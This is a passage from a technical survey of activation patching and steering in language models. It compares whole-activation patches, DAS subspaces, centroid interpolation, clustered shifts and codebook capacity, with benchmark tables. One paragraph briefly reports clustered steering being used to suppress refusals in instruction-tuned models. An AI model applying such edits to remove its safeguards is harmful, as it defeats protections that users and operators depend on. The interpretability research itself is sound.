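*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) describes a related experiment on whether tasks occupy separate regions. It replaced the part of an activation that represents the task with a random mixture of several task vectors and left the rest unchanged. The network's predictions followed the whole mixture, whereas they would have followed its largest component if the network selected the nearest task. Evidently, the activations a network normally produces can cluster by task even though points between the clusters are also meaningful to the network.

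### Measuring control and damage separately

Task accuracy measures whether an edit installed the desired feature, but not what else it changed. Huang and colleagues designed the RAVEL benchmark to measure both. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with several attributes. The attributes of a city are its country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude.

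Suppose the attribute to change is the continent of Paris, and the donor is Tokyo. RAVEL asks two kinds of question after the patch:

- Cause is the share of questions about the target attribute that the model now answers with the donor's value. "Paris is in the continent of" should give "Asia".
- Iso, short for isolation, is the share of questions about other attributes that the model still answers with the recipient's value, averaged over those attributes. "People in Paris speak" should still give "French".

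The overall score gives them equal weight:

Disentangle = ½ (Cause + Iso)

Huang and colleagues patched the residual stream of Llama 2 7B at the last token of the city or other item. Copying the whole activation scored 40.5% on held-out items and 39.5% on held-out question wordings. They don't report Cause and Iso separately for this patch.

By this measure, copying the whole activation was worse than leaving the model alone. Its Cause and Iso add up to only 81%, for a score of about 40%. A patch that did nothing would score about 48%, because the unedited model answers roughly 95% of the questions correctly and the patch's Cause would be close to zero. A patch that copied every attribute perfectly would have a Cause near 100% and an Iso near 0%, for a score of about 50%. The 81% total also means that copying the activation failed to transfer the target attribute in at least 19% of cases.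 Huang and colleagues note that attributes may be spread over several tokens or layers, which could explain some of these failures.

The equal weighting is debatable, since someone who wants to change a behaviour may be willing to accept some damage. The separate scores are more useful than the average for comparing edits.

Isolation is also not always the right goal. A city's country determines its continent, so if Paris were in Japan, it would be in Asia. An edit that changed the country but left the continent as Europe would make the model's information about Paris inconsistent, yet it would score well on RAVEL.

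### Replacing only a learned subspace

If a whole activation carries too much across, the obvious remedy is to copy less of it. The difficulty is knowing which part to copy, because a network rarely keeps an attribute in a few neurons of its own. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the part from examples. It looks for a subspace, meaning a set of directions and all their combinations, that holds the target attribute. The patch then takes the donor's values in this subspace and the recipient's values everywhere else:

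x_new = (I − WᵀW)x + WᵀWx′

Here x is the recipient's activation and x′ is the donor's. The rows of the matrix W are k perpendicular unit vectors, and multiplying a vector by WᵀW keeps only the part that lies in their span. I is the identity matrix.

Suppose the activation for Paris is (3, −1) and the one for Tokyo is (1, 3), and the network stores the continent along (0.6, 0.8) and the language along (0.8, −0.6). Each attribute then depends on both coordinates. Paris measures 1 for continent and 3 for language, while Tokyo measures 3 and −1. DAS with one row, W = (0.6, 0.8), moves Paris two units along the continent direction, to (4.2, 0.6). The new activation measures 3 for continent, like Tokyo, and 3 for language, like Paris.

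Training finds W as follows:

1. Choose a recipient, a donor and a question about the target attribute.
2. Patch the activation using the current W.
3. Measure how much probability the model gives to the donor's answer.
4. Adjust W by gradient descent to raise this probability, without changing the model.
5. Repeat with many pairs, then test W on new ones.

Like interpolation, the copying in distributed alignment search (DAS) can be written as an addition that depends on the recipient, x + WᵀW(x′ − x), where x is the recipient's activation, x′ is the donor's, and the rows of W are an orthonormal basis for the copied subspace. The resulting activation always matches the donor's in that subspace, so DAS avoids the overshooting that a fixed steering vector can cause.

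The next table compares DAS with other narrow patches on held-out items. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which activations vary most. The masking method learns which individual neurons to copy. Multi-task DAS also penalises the subspace during training if a patch changes the answers about other attributes.

| Part replaced | Cause, cities | Iso, cities | Overall, cities | Overall, all five types |
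|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | – | – | – | 40.5% |
| PCA directions | 42.2% | 35.2% | 38.7% | 39.5% |
| SAE features | 23.7% | 81.9% | 52.8% | 48.6% |
| Neurons chosen by a learned mask | 61.0% | 52.6% | 56.8% | 52.2% |
| DAS subspace | 73.0% | 51.3% | 62.1% | 56.5% |
| Multi-task DAS subspace | 57.1% | 89.8% | 73.4% | 60.1% |

Patching a learned subspace gives much better control than patching the whole activation, but ordinary DAS still changes about half the other answers about cities, because nothing in its training discourages this. When Huang and colleagues used DAS to change a city's country, 84% of patches succeeded, but the other attributes stayed the same only 30% of the time. Multi-task DAS raised that figure to 83%, while the success rate fell to 66%.

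Replacement can preserve context if the training specifies which context to preserve. Multi-task DAS protects a listed set of attributes, and RAVEL tests the same list. The scores don't measure whether other information about Paris in the activation changed, such as its population or its museums. The replaced subspace can also be large. Huang and colleagues tried subspaces of 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 dimensions, the largest being half of the full 4,096, and for most attributes either 512 or 2,048 gave the best overall score.

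Some attributes are also hard to separate. None of the five supervised methods separated country from language or latitude from longitude, although language and continent could be separated. On verbs, multi-task DAS had an Iso of 90.2% but a Cause of only 8.8%, so it preserved the other attributes mainly by failing to change the target. A verb's definition, pronunciation and past tense all depend on which word it is, and the model may not store them separately.

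The poor result for SAE features may be due more to that particular SAE than to SAEs in general. It had 16,384 features, far fewer than the largest SAEs of the same year, and Huang and colleagues trained it on only 100,000 sentences for each type of item. RAVEL doesn't test a fixed steering vector, so these scores show that narrow replacement beats whole replacement, but not that it beats steering.

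Grant and colleagues also warn that any partial patch can produce an activation the network would never compute itself, because it combines parts of two real activations.

### Choosing the donor

In a whole-activation patch, the researcher can vary only the donor once the layer and position are fixed. For example, if the goal is to move Madrid out of Europe without changing its language, Tokyo is a poor donor. Lima would change the continent and keep the Spanish, but it would also change the country, time zone and coordinates.

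To get a replacement activation, a researcher can copy a random member of the target cluster, average several members, or copy the member nearest to the activation being replaced.

The earlier formulas show what each does to context. Take the shift, m_B + r, as the ideal, because it keeps the recipient's offset. Suppose that both clusters have total variance V and that offsets in one are unrelated to those in the other. The average squared distance from the ideal is then

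V + V/n

where n is the number of donors in the average. One random donor gives 2V, two give 1.5V, and a very large number give V, which is the result for the centroid. Averaging therefore removes the donor's irrelevant context, but it can't restore the recipient's. It also gives up the main attraction of an exemplar, which is that the network has really produced it.

The nearest member could do better than V, because its offset may resemble r. Any improvement depends on the size of the collection and the number of ways contexts differ. If they differ in thousands of independent ways, even the nearest of many donors would match only a few of them. The nearest member of a cluster may also lie near the cluster's edge and represent the target feature weakly.

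None of the studies described here compares these three choices in the same language model on the same task. Researchers usually pick one for convenience. Hendel and colleagues overwrite the activation with a single exemplar. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) averages over 100 prompts, each with 60 examples, before overwriting. By the formula, such an average is almost a centroid, because its offset from the centroid is typically a tenth as long as a single donor's. *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* also averages, and finds that donor prompts with more examples give higher accuracy, but this result concerns the quality of each donor rather than the number of donors.

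Wang and colleagues come closest to choosing a nearby donor. They store ten activations for each task, along with the prompts that produced them. For each new question, a separate classifier scores its similarity to every stored prompt, and the system uses the saved activations only if the best score passes a threshold. The classifier compares text rather than activations, mainly to find the right task. This method doesn't test whether the closest of several donors for that task is the best one.

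There is clearer evidence that activations copied from the same source can have different effects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) had two models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, reason through questions step by step and saved the activation at every token of the reasoning. It then prompted them to answer the same question immediately and replaced the activation at the prompt's last token with one of the saved ones. Some saved activations led to the right answer and others did not. Even reasoning that ended in a wrong answer could contain an activation that led to the right one.

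Any disturbance to the model could produce part of such an effect. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) checked this by rotating successful donor activations towards random directions while keeping their length constant. The success rate fell steadily as the angle increased, to 20.7% when the direction was completely random. About a fifth of the apparent successes therefore required only the donor activation's length.

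## Steering towards a centroid compared with adding a vector

A centroid is an average over many inputs, so it contains mostly what they share, whereas an activation copied from a single input also contains information about that input's context. To test steering with centroids, Shafran and colleagues divided the activations of two language models into thousands of regions and moved activations part of the way to a region's centroid. They compared the resulting text with text from models steered by adding vectors.

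### Regions as Gaussian clouds

The regions come from a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), which describes an activation x in region k as

x = m_k + W_k z + ε

Here m_k is the region's centroid, the ten columns of the matrix W_k are the region's main directions of variation, z holds the activation's ten coordinates along them, and ε is noise. The model therefore splits the activation's offset from the centroid into a structured part, W_k z, and the noise ε. Rotating the ten directions among themselves and adjusting z to match gives an equally good model, so the subspace they span is well defined, but a single column may have no meaning of its own.

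Each region is a Gaussian cloud that can be long in some directions and thin in others. K-means assigns an activation to the nearest centroid, whereas an MFA gives the probability that each region produced it:

R_k(x) = π_k N(x | m_k, C_k) / Σ_j π_j N(x | m_j, C_j)

In this formula, π_k is the share of activations in region k, C_k is the region's covariance, and N is the Gaussian density. Suppose two equally common regions lie on a line, the first centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 3 and the second at 10 with a standard deviation of 1. K-means would assign an activation at 6.5 to the second region, because that centre is nearer. But the MFA gives the first region a probability of 94%, because the activation is about two standard deviations from the first region's centre and three and a half from the second's.

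Shafran and colleagues chose starting centroids by running k-means on 4 million activations. They then used gradient descent to adjust the centroids, directions, noise and region sizes to maximize the probability their model gave to 100 million activations from The Pile, a large public text collection. They fitted 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions at layers 6 and 18 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 8 and 22 of Llama-3.1-8B.

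To steer towards a centroid, the researcher picks a target region and moves x a fraction a of the way to its centroid, whichever region x started in. This does not use the region probabilities. To apply a shift, the researcher must also know which centroid to subtract.

The information a centroid carries depends on the region. In Llama, moving towards the centroid of one broad region promoted the tokens "Superman", "Batman" and "Gotham", so it could steer a text towards superheroes. In Gemma, the centroid of a narrow region for the token "developing" promoted vaguer words such as "methodologies" and "rapidly". The region's local directions separated developing symptoms, developing countries and drug development. The sense of the word was therefore in the offset from the centroid, which shrinks when the activation is interpolated towards the centroid.

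### The steering benchmark

For each method and layer, Shafran and colleagues picked 250 centroids or features at random. They had the model continue the words "I think that" while they edited its activations, and collected eight completions of up to 50 tokens at each strength. GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, rated each completion from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the target concept (c) and for fluency (f). The final score is the harmonic mean:

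score = 2cf / (c + f)

They kept the best strength for each centroid or feature. This procedure follows *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for steering methods, but omits one of the benchmark's three ratings.

Shafran and colleagues compared steering towards centroids with four other methods. Three added vectors taken from SAE features, differences in means, or ReFT-r1, which trains one direction per concept on labelled examples. The fourth was prompting, with an opening sentence that stated the concept.

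On Gemma, steering towards centroids roughly doubled the median score of the SAE features. On Llama, it raised the median by about a third on average, although layer 8 was an exception. Centroids also beat differences in means in most settings, but ReFT-r1 and prompting did better than centroids. Using more regions brought no consistent gain.

The centroids' advantage came from the concept ratings. Their fluency was lower than that of SAE features in all twelve comparisons, as the mean ratings at the selected strengths show:

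| Method | Gemma, layer 6 | Gemma, layer 18 | Llama, layer 8 | Llama, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.010 | 1.010 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Difference in means | 1.002 | 1.003 | 0.980 | 0.990 |
| SAE features | 0.967 | 1.004 | 0.938 | 0.962 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.927 | 0.958 | 0.933 | 0.863 |
| Centroids, 1,000 regions | 0.869 | 0.897 | 0.935 | 0.954 |
| Centroids, 8,000 regions | 0.844 | 0.847 | 0.902 | 0.904 |
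| Centroids, 32,000 regions | 0.841 | 0.855 | 0.912 | 0.892 |

Fluency losses of this size lower the harmonic mean only slightly. At a fluency of 1, raising the concept rating from 0.2 to 0.4 increases the score from 0.33 to 0.57. If fluency then falls to 0.85, the score is still 0.54.

Lower fluency may also result from stronger steering rather than a fault specific to centroids. A vector that hardly changes the output leaves the text fluent, and ReFT-r1, which steers well, also produced less fluent text than the SAE features did. A fairer comparison would measure fluency at the same concept rating.

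Using the same completions to choose the best strength and to report the score inflates every method's result. This probably doesn't explain the centroids' lead, because Shafran and colleagues also tried every SAE feature with its sign reversed and kept the better version, which gave the SAE features about twice as many chances to score well.

### Interpolating and adding the same vectors

The benchmark varies both the vectors and how they are used. The comparison of added and interpolated centroids mentioned earlier separates the two. Shafran and colleagues ran this ablation (an experiment that changes one part of a method at a time) at layer 18 of Gemma, using 100 centroids from the model with 32,000 regions, and repeated it with 100 SAE features.

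| Vector | Interpolation | Addition | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid | 0.240 ± 0.20 | 0.124 ± 0.14 | 4.8 |
| SAE feature | 0.177 ± 0.19 | 0.195 ± 0.21 | 0.6 |

The values in the last column assume that the spreads are standard deviations and the samples are independent, so the standard error of each mean is a tenth of its spread. The gap for centroids is far too large to be due to chance. The gap for SAE features could easily be noise, although Shafran and colleagues say performance "degraded sharply" under interpolation. Interpolated centroids beat added SAE features by only about one and a half standard errors in this sample, so the case that centroids steer better depends on the larger benchmark.

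Interpolating towards a centroid and adding it are more alike than Shafran and colleagues' conclusion suggests. They conclude that addition is a poor fit because a centroid mainly encodes an absolute position. But as with saved task activations, interpolating by a gives the next layer the same rescaled input as adding the centroid with strength a/(1 − a). For example, interpolating by 0.8 is equivalent to adding four times the centroid.

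The range of strengths is therefore crucial. For interpolation, Shafran and colleagues list values from 0.15 to 0.80. For adding centroids, they say only that they used the same values as above, which could mean either the interpolation values or the range for SAE features, 0.4 to 100.

If the additions used the interpolation list, they were equivalent to interpolating by only 0.13 to 0.44. Giglemiani and colleagues found that the output usually changes fastest between 30% and 70% of the way from one activation to another, so many of these additions may have been too small to change the output much. The ablation would then mainly show that a weak edit has less effect than a strong one.

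If the additions used the SAE range, they were equivalent to interpolating by 0.29 to 0.99, which covers the useful strengths. The poor result would then need another explanation, such as the extra length that addition gives the residual stream.

An SAE feature is a direction and has no location, so the halfway point when interpolating towards it depends on how long the researcher makes the vector. The half of the ablation that interpolates towards SAE features therefore gives little evidence about whether they behave like points.

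The experiment also doesn't test adding the difference between two centroids, the condition that matters most for comparing replacement with steering. Shafran and colleagues did compute difference-in-means vectors, but from separate sets of written examples and for other concepts. A direct test would compare interpolation, adding the difference between the centroids, and full replacement, using the same activations and the same target region.

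### Different concepts and a prompt with little context

Each unsupervised method steered towards its own concepts. For centroids, a language model described each region from the contexts that fitted it best. Shafran and colleagues took the descriptions of SAE features from Neuronpedia, a public database of these features. If a description is wrong, the concept rating will be low even when the edit has a strong and consistent effect.

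Wu and colleagues warn that Neuronpedia's automatic descriptions often focus on particular tokens and miss more abstract features. They attribute part of the SAEs' poor performance in their own tests to these labels. The concepts may also differ in difficulty. A model can easily mention superheroes in a sentence that begins "I think that", but it would struggle to include a punctuation pattern or an error message. Some of the centroids' lead may therefore come from better labels or easier concepts.

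The difference-in-means vectors share this problem because Shafran and colleagues trained them on the SAE descriptions, using 72 examples with each concept and 72 without it. No method in the benchmark added a vector to steer towards the centroids' own concepts.

The prompt is a greater limitation for judging replacement, because its three common words give the model almost no context that replacement could erase. Suppose a user asks for a soup recipe and a researcher steers the model towards superheroes. A strong interpolation might produce a fluent paragraph about Superman with no recipe in it, which would get full marks for concept and fluency even though the edit had erased the request.

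Shafran and colleagues left out the rating that would detect this failure. In AxBench, the judge also rates how well the response relates to the instruction, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of all three ratings, so a response that ignores the instruction scores zero.

### Added vectors against prompting

Wu and colleagues applied the full test to added vectors, using the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each of 500 concepts per layer, they generated 72 training responses that expressed the concept and combined them with 72 ordinary ones. The steered models answered ten instructions per concept at 14 strengths. Wu and colleagues used five of the instructions to choose the best strength and reported the score on the other five, which avoids the inflation in the centroid benchmark.

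| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Average of four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.630 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.322 | 0.239 |
| SAE features | 0.177 | 0.191 | 0.165 |

Prompting performed best by a wide margin on average, and its lead grew with model size. ReFT-r1 did almost as well as prompting in the earlier layer of the small model.

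ReFT-r1 also steers by addition. It trains each direction both to detect the concept and to make the model more likely to write the example responses. Its average score was more than twice that of a difference in means. Its vectors also beat interpolation towards centroids in the centroid benchmark, so the choice of vector can matter more than the choice between addition and interpolation.

A vector that detects a concept well may still steer poorly. Differences in means were among the best methods for recognising whether a text contained a concept, on a par with ReFT-r1, but they steered far less well. Similarly, a centroid may identify a region accurately, but moving an activation to it may stop the model from producing a sensible next word.

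With every method, the model followed the instruction less well as the addition got stronger. Addition keeps the original activation in the sum, but the model may no longer use it. As strength increased, the concept rating rose and then fell in earlier layers, but mostly kept rising in later layers.

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, reached a similar conclusion with a different test. They wrote 210 open-ended prompts, such as the introduction to a haiku, that a model could answer while mentioning almost any topic. Their coherence rating covers grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt, so it can detect lost context. Across four models from the GPT-2, Gemma and Llama families, they found that editing activations often reduced coherence and did worse than simple prompting.

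Some of the edits Bhalla and colleagues tested were closer to replacement than to addition. For SAEs, they set the chosen feature to a multiple of the largest feature strength in the activation, then rebuilt the whole activation from the features. For steering vectors, they added the vector. Both approaches reduced coherence, even on prompts they had designed to be easy to steer.

### Blending shifts between clusters

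A researcher can account for regions without discarding the offset by choosing which vector to add based on where the activation lies. Abdullaev and colleagues do this with the mixture of cluster-to-cluster shifts described earlier, which they call concept heterogeneity-aware representation steering (CHaRS). They match source clusters to target clusters by optimal transport, using the squared distances between their centroids. This gives a table P, where P_ij is the share of the activations that should move from source cluster i to target cluster j.

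The edit is

x becomes x + α Σ_ij w_ij(x)(b_j − a_i)

where a_i and b_j are the centroids of the source and target clusters and α is the steering strength. Each weight w_ij(x) is proportional to P_ij exp(−‖x − a_i‖² / 2σ²), and the weights add up to 1. The width σ controls how quickly a cluster's influence fades with distance. Abdullaev and colleagues set it from the median of the squared distances between x and the centroids.

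They first tried to suppress refusals in seven instruction-tuned models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The clustered method was more effective than a single vector on all seven, usually by a few percentage points. One point corresponds to about one test prompt, so the differences on individual models are weak evidence. The number of clusters had no predictable effect. For at least two models, the reported result was the best from a sweep over the number of clusters, a setting that a single vector doesn't have.

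Sending an activation to the wrong target cluster can evidently work less well than ignoring the clusters. On one model, Abdullaev and colleagues compared optimal transport with two simpler ways of matching clusters, one that paired nearest clusters and another that treated all pairs equally. With five clusters, both simpler methods were clearly less effective than a single vector.

The toxicity experiment used Linear-AcT for comparison, a method from Rodríguez and colleagues that multiplies each coordinate by a number and adds a constant. The models continued 1,000 prompts likely to elicit toxic text, and a trained classifier and a language model separately judged the continuations. In the table, higher perplexity means the model predicts Wikipedia text worse, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

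| Model | Edit | Toxic, classifier | Toxic, language model | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | None | 2.93% | 10.77% | 14.40 | 53.03% |
| | Linear-AcT | 0.67% | 4.60% | 14.62 | 51.77% |
| | CHaRS | 0.53% | 3.63% | 15.06 | 50.69% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 4.80% | 14.60% | 9.17 | 65.52% |
| | Linear-AcT | 1.93% | 7.73% | 9.32 | 64.64% |
| | CHaRS | 1.23% | 4.80% | 9.85 | 64.48% |
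| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 3.43% | 10.27% | 10.13 | 74.26% |
| | Linear-AcT | 1.80% | 6.10% | 10.36 | 73.65% |
| | CHaRS | 1.03% | 4.97% | 10.61 | 73.41% |

The clustered shifts reduced toxicity more than Linear-AcT did on every model. They also raised perplexity and lowered MMLU each time, although Abdullaev and colleagues say there was no loss of general ability relative to Linear-AcT. The losses are small, but it is unclear whether Linear-AcT could have reached the same toxicity with equal losses.

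A third test steered an image generator, FLUX.1, towards a visual style. In paired comparisons, 44 people judged which image better matched the style and which better matched the original caption. For style, they preferred CHaRS to Linear-AcT in 79% of choices with the sketch style and 54% with cyberpunk, though the 54% could be due to chance. For content, which the edit should preserve, they preferred CHaRS in 63% of choices with sketch and 60% with cyberpunk. But one of Abdullaev and colleagues' examples shows cars instead of the horses in the caption. They describe this as preserving the meaning because both are means of transport.

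Abdullaev and colleagues also tried letting each cluster have its own spread along every dimension, so that the edit could reshape the offset as well as move it, but this brought no improvement. Makarov found that CHaRS was statistically equivalent to adding the plain difference in means, so the gains over a single vector may owe more to tuning or chance than to the clusters.

### Picking one shift per attention head

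Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IDEEA*, also make the shift depend on the cluster, but they choose a single shift instead of blending several. Their method edits the outputs of individual attention heads:

1. Record each head's output for examples that show the target behaviour and examples that violate it.
2. Train a linear classifier on each head's outputs and keep the heads whose classifiers are most accurate.
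3. In each of these heads, use k-means to divide both groups of outputs into the same number of clusters, between two and six.
4. Pair every negative cluster with one positive cluster, so that the resulting shifts point in directions that are as similar as possible.
5. During generation, choose one of these shifts for the current output and add it.

Wang and colleagues tried two rules for the last step. The nearest-cluster rule uses the closest centroid's shift. The min-perp rule uses the shift with the smallest component perpendicular to the current output, which tends to change the output's direction as little as possible. Both rules steer the output whether or not it needs steering. For example, if the closest centroid already belongs to a positive cluster, the nearest-cluster rule still pushes the output further along the shift.

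The main test used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite answers based on common misconceptions. The score combines truth with informativeness because a model could avoid saying anything false by always answering "I have no comment". The most direct comparison is with inference-time intervention (ITI), which adds one fixed difference in means to each selected head. Another comparison is with spectral editing of activations (SEA), which keeps the parts of the residual stream associated with truthful examples and removes those associated with untruthful ones.

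| Model | No steering | ITI | SEA | IDEEA, min-perp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 56.7% | 50.9% | 87.3% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.6% | 75.2% | 83.5% | 79.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 77.7% | 81.0% | 78.5% | 79.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.9% | 68.1% | 72.7% | 81.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.5% | 77.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 27.9% | 46.3% | 27.1% | 57.2% |
| Average | 60.1% | 66.4% | 70.7% | 75.2% |

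Wang and colleagues report average relative gains over the unsteered model of 34.2% for min-perp, 28.5% for nearest-cluster, 17.4% for SEA and 16.2% for ITI. Adding a single vector to the residual stream gained 10.8%. They used cross-validation for all of these figures, choosing the settings on one part of the test questions and measuring the score on another.

Gemma 2 2B contributes about half of min-perp's average gain, because its unsteered score was so low. Without that model, the average gains are 20% for min-perp, 6% for ITI and 21% for SEA. Min-perp still beats ITI's single vector on average, although ITI did better on two of the six models. It no longer beats SEA, which deletes part of the activation, so on these questions an edit that discards information could compete with one that preserves the offset.

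The clearest benefit was fewer uninformative answers. On Llama 2, ITI raised their share from 37% to 45%, while min-perp cut it to 15%. Wang and colleagues suggest that truthful answers occupy several regions, including one for non-answers, and that a single vector can move every input into whichever region the model reaches most easily. But the single vector in the residual stream also cut the share, to 17%, so this explanation may apply to ITI but not to single vectors in general.

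Making the method more flexible lowered its score. In one variant, each output used the difference between its nearest positive and nearest negative centroids, with no fixed pairing. This variant scored lower than the nearest-cluster rule on all six models, by 3.3 percentage points on average. Letting the number of clusters vary between heads lowered the score by another 4.1 points. For several models, the best settings used only two clusters. These results suggest that clustering helps by slightly correcting a single direction, and that shifts between small, noisy clusters are less reliable.

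Editing many layers causes another difficulty, because edits to early layers change the inputs to later heads, whose centroids may then no longer fit. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but do not measure it. Abdullaev and colleagues reduce the problem in their toxicity and image tests by computing each layer's clusters after steering the layers before it.

On other tasks, the gains over single vectors were smaller or less certain. When Wang and colleagues steered Llama 3 to turn left-leaning statements into right-leaning ones, min-perp succeeded 50.6% of the time, compared with 45.6% for the single vector in the residual stream. This difference was smaller than the variation between parts of the test. On malicious prompts, nearest-cluster steering produced more safe answers than either single-vector method, but fewer than adding an SAE feature.

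Wang and colleagues also steered Llama 3 in a game in which the model divides money between itself and a partner. They measured how strongly its choices reflected each of four traits, such as competitiveness or concern for equality. The average score across the traits was 0.25 without steering, 0.51 with ITI and 0.55 with the nearest-cluster rule. It was 0.53 with a system prompt that only named the desired kind of person, and 0.73 with one that also stated how such a person decides. Wang and colleagues treat 0.73 as an artificial upper bound because that prompt states the criterion, but in practice anyone who can state the behaviour they want could write it.

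## How much information a centroid or code leaves out

A steering edit can add a new feature and destroy context at the same time, so a steering test measures both effects together. Researchers can measure the loss of context alone by replacing each activation with its own centroid or closest codes. This replacement is not meant to change behaviour, so any drop in the network's performance comes from information that the substitute lacks.

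### How many bits a code can carry

Tamkin and colleagues calculate an upper limit by counting the selections a codebook allows. The order of the active codes makes no difference to their sum, so with C codes, of which k are active, the limit is

bits = log₂ [C! / (k! (C − k)!)]

rounded up. With 10,000 codes and one active, this is log₂ 10,000 = 13.3, or 14 bits. With eight active, there are about 2.5 × 10²⁷ possible selections, which takes 91 bits.

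| What the layer passes on | Maximum bits |
|---|---|
| 1,024 numbers at 16 bits each | 16,384 |
| 1,024 numbers at 4 bits each | 4,096 |
| 100 codes out of 10,000 | 804 |
| 8 codes out of 10,000 | 91 |
| 1 code out of 10,000 | 14 |

The comparison with 16,384 bits overstates the compression in the Wikipedia model. Each of its attention heads has a separate codebook and outputs only 64 numbers, or 1,024 bits, so eight codes cut a head's capacity by a factor of 11 rather than 180. The residual stream also stays continuous.

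Networks rarely use a codebook's full capacity. In the number-language model, the first MLP used only 11 of its 10,000 codes, roughly one for each digit. Eleven codes can carry at most 3.5 bits, enough to record the current digit but nothing about what came before it. Garg and colleagues found that their system used its 400 codes unevenly, equivalent to using 139 equally common codes, or 7.1 bits. Tripling the codebook to 1,200 codes raised this to only 185, or 7.5 bits.

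The same arithmetic applies to centroids. Naming one of 1,000 clusters takes 10 bits, and naming one of 32,000 takes 15.

A limit on capacity does harm only if the network has more useful information to send than the limit allows. Shiba (2026), in *The Compression Gap*, looked for such a limit in robot control. One type of controller turned each sequence of 32 movements into eight codes from a list of 1,000, or about 80 bits, while the other produced continuous movements. Shiba gave both types progressively better image encoders, which process the camera pictures, and measured how often the robot completed its task.

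| Image encoder | Continuous movements | Eight codes |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 36.4% | 53.8% |
| SigLIP | 57.6% | 57.4% |
| SigLIP 2 | 62.8% | 44.2% |
| DINOv2 | 63.8% | 51.0% |

Replacing ResNet-18 with SigLIP raised the continuous controller's success rate by 21.2 percentage points and the coded controller's by 3.6. In a larger model, the gains were 26.0 and 10.4 points. Shiba concludes that the codes already held as much information as they could, so they could not pass on the extra visual detail. This may be part of the explanation, but a capacity limit should make performance level off, and the coded controller did almost ten points worse with SigLIP 2 than with the weakest encoder. With that weakest encoder, the coded controller did better than the continuous one. Each figure comes from a single training run.

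### The distance between an activation and its centroid

Shafran and colleagues measured how much centroids leave out by reconstructing 10 million activations from Wikipedia text. They replaced each activation with its nearest k-means centroid and calculated the mean squared error, which is the average squared length of the within-cluster offset divided by the number of dimensions. They also measured the reconstruction error of their MFA, which adds ten local directions to each centroid, and of publicly available SAEs.

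| Model and layer | 1,000 centroids | 32,000 centroids | MFA, 32,000 regions | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 6 | 1.530 | 1.104 | 0.800 | 0.592 |
| Gemma, layer 18 | 7.629 | 5.966 | 4.477 | 4.595 |
| Llama, layer 8 | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.023 |
| Llama, layer 22 | 0.086 | 0.066 | 0.045 | 0.038 |

Errors are comparable only within a row, because activation lengths vary widely between models and layers. Across all sizes, centroids alone had 1.3 to 1.5 times the error of an MFA with the same number of regions, so the ten local directions captured only about a quarter to a third of the squared offset. The rest was spread over other directions, which means a short list of local variations can't describe most of what a centroid leaves out.

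Adding centroids is an inefficient way to reduce the error. In Gemma's layer 6, using 32 times as many centroids reduced the error by 28%. If that trend continued, halving the remaining error would take about 50 million centroids, half the number of activations that Shafran and colleagues used to fit their regions.

They state that SAEs had a lower error in every setting, but their results contradict this. The largest MFA did slightly better than the SAE at layer 18 of Gemma, and at layer 8 of Llama even 1,000 plain centroids had less than a third of the SAE's error. The Llama result is strange enough to suggest a problem with that SAE or how they applied it.

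Theory also doesn't predict a consistent winner between SAEs and the MFA. *SplInterp* (2025) analyses autoencoders that divide the space into regions and apply a separate linear formula in each. The most accurate autoencoder of this kind combines a centroid with local directions, using as many directions as each region needs. SAEs give up some of that accuracy to get sparse features, and the MFA loses some because it uses ten directions in every region.

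Engineers who use clusters for compression usually also keep each vector's offset from its centroid. *Infrathon* (2026), a benchmark in which language models try to speed up AI systems, includes a human-designed method for compressing the keys and values that attention layers store. The method records the nearest of 256 centroids and a rounded version of the offset. For a vector of 128 numbers, the centroid's index takes 8 bits and the offset takes 272.

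### From error in the vector to error in the output

Mean squared error weights every direction equally, but later layers are more sensitive to some directions than others. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation has no effect on later layers and the second has a large effect. An error of 5 in the first coordinate adds a hundred times as much to the mean squared error as an error of 0.5 in the second, but only the second error might change the next word.

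A behavioural test therefore writes the reconstruction back into the network and measures the next-token loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, describes a common way to put this loss on a scale:

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

H_orig is the normal loss, H* is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and H₀ is the loss when zeros replace it. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one no better than zeros scores 0.

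Several results show how loosely the two kinds of error are related:

- *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six SAEs at one site in Gemma-3 1B on three tasks. The share of variance an SAE missed had almost no correlation (between −0.11 and 0.03) with two measures of how badly its features accounted for the model's behaviour.
- In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, SAEs trained to preserve the model's output made large errors in the vector that hardly affected the output. When the experimenters lengthened these errors, the output stayed almost the same up to a length of about 50 and then changed sharply, much like an activation leaving a plateau.
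- *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports that its reconstructions lowered the next-token loss compared with the original activations. A reconstruction can evidently discard material that was interfering with the prediction. The method uses the next token to choose layers, which could have leaked the answer, but control experiments indicated that this was not the cause.

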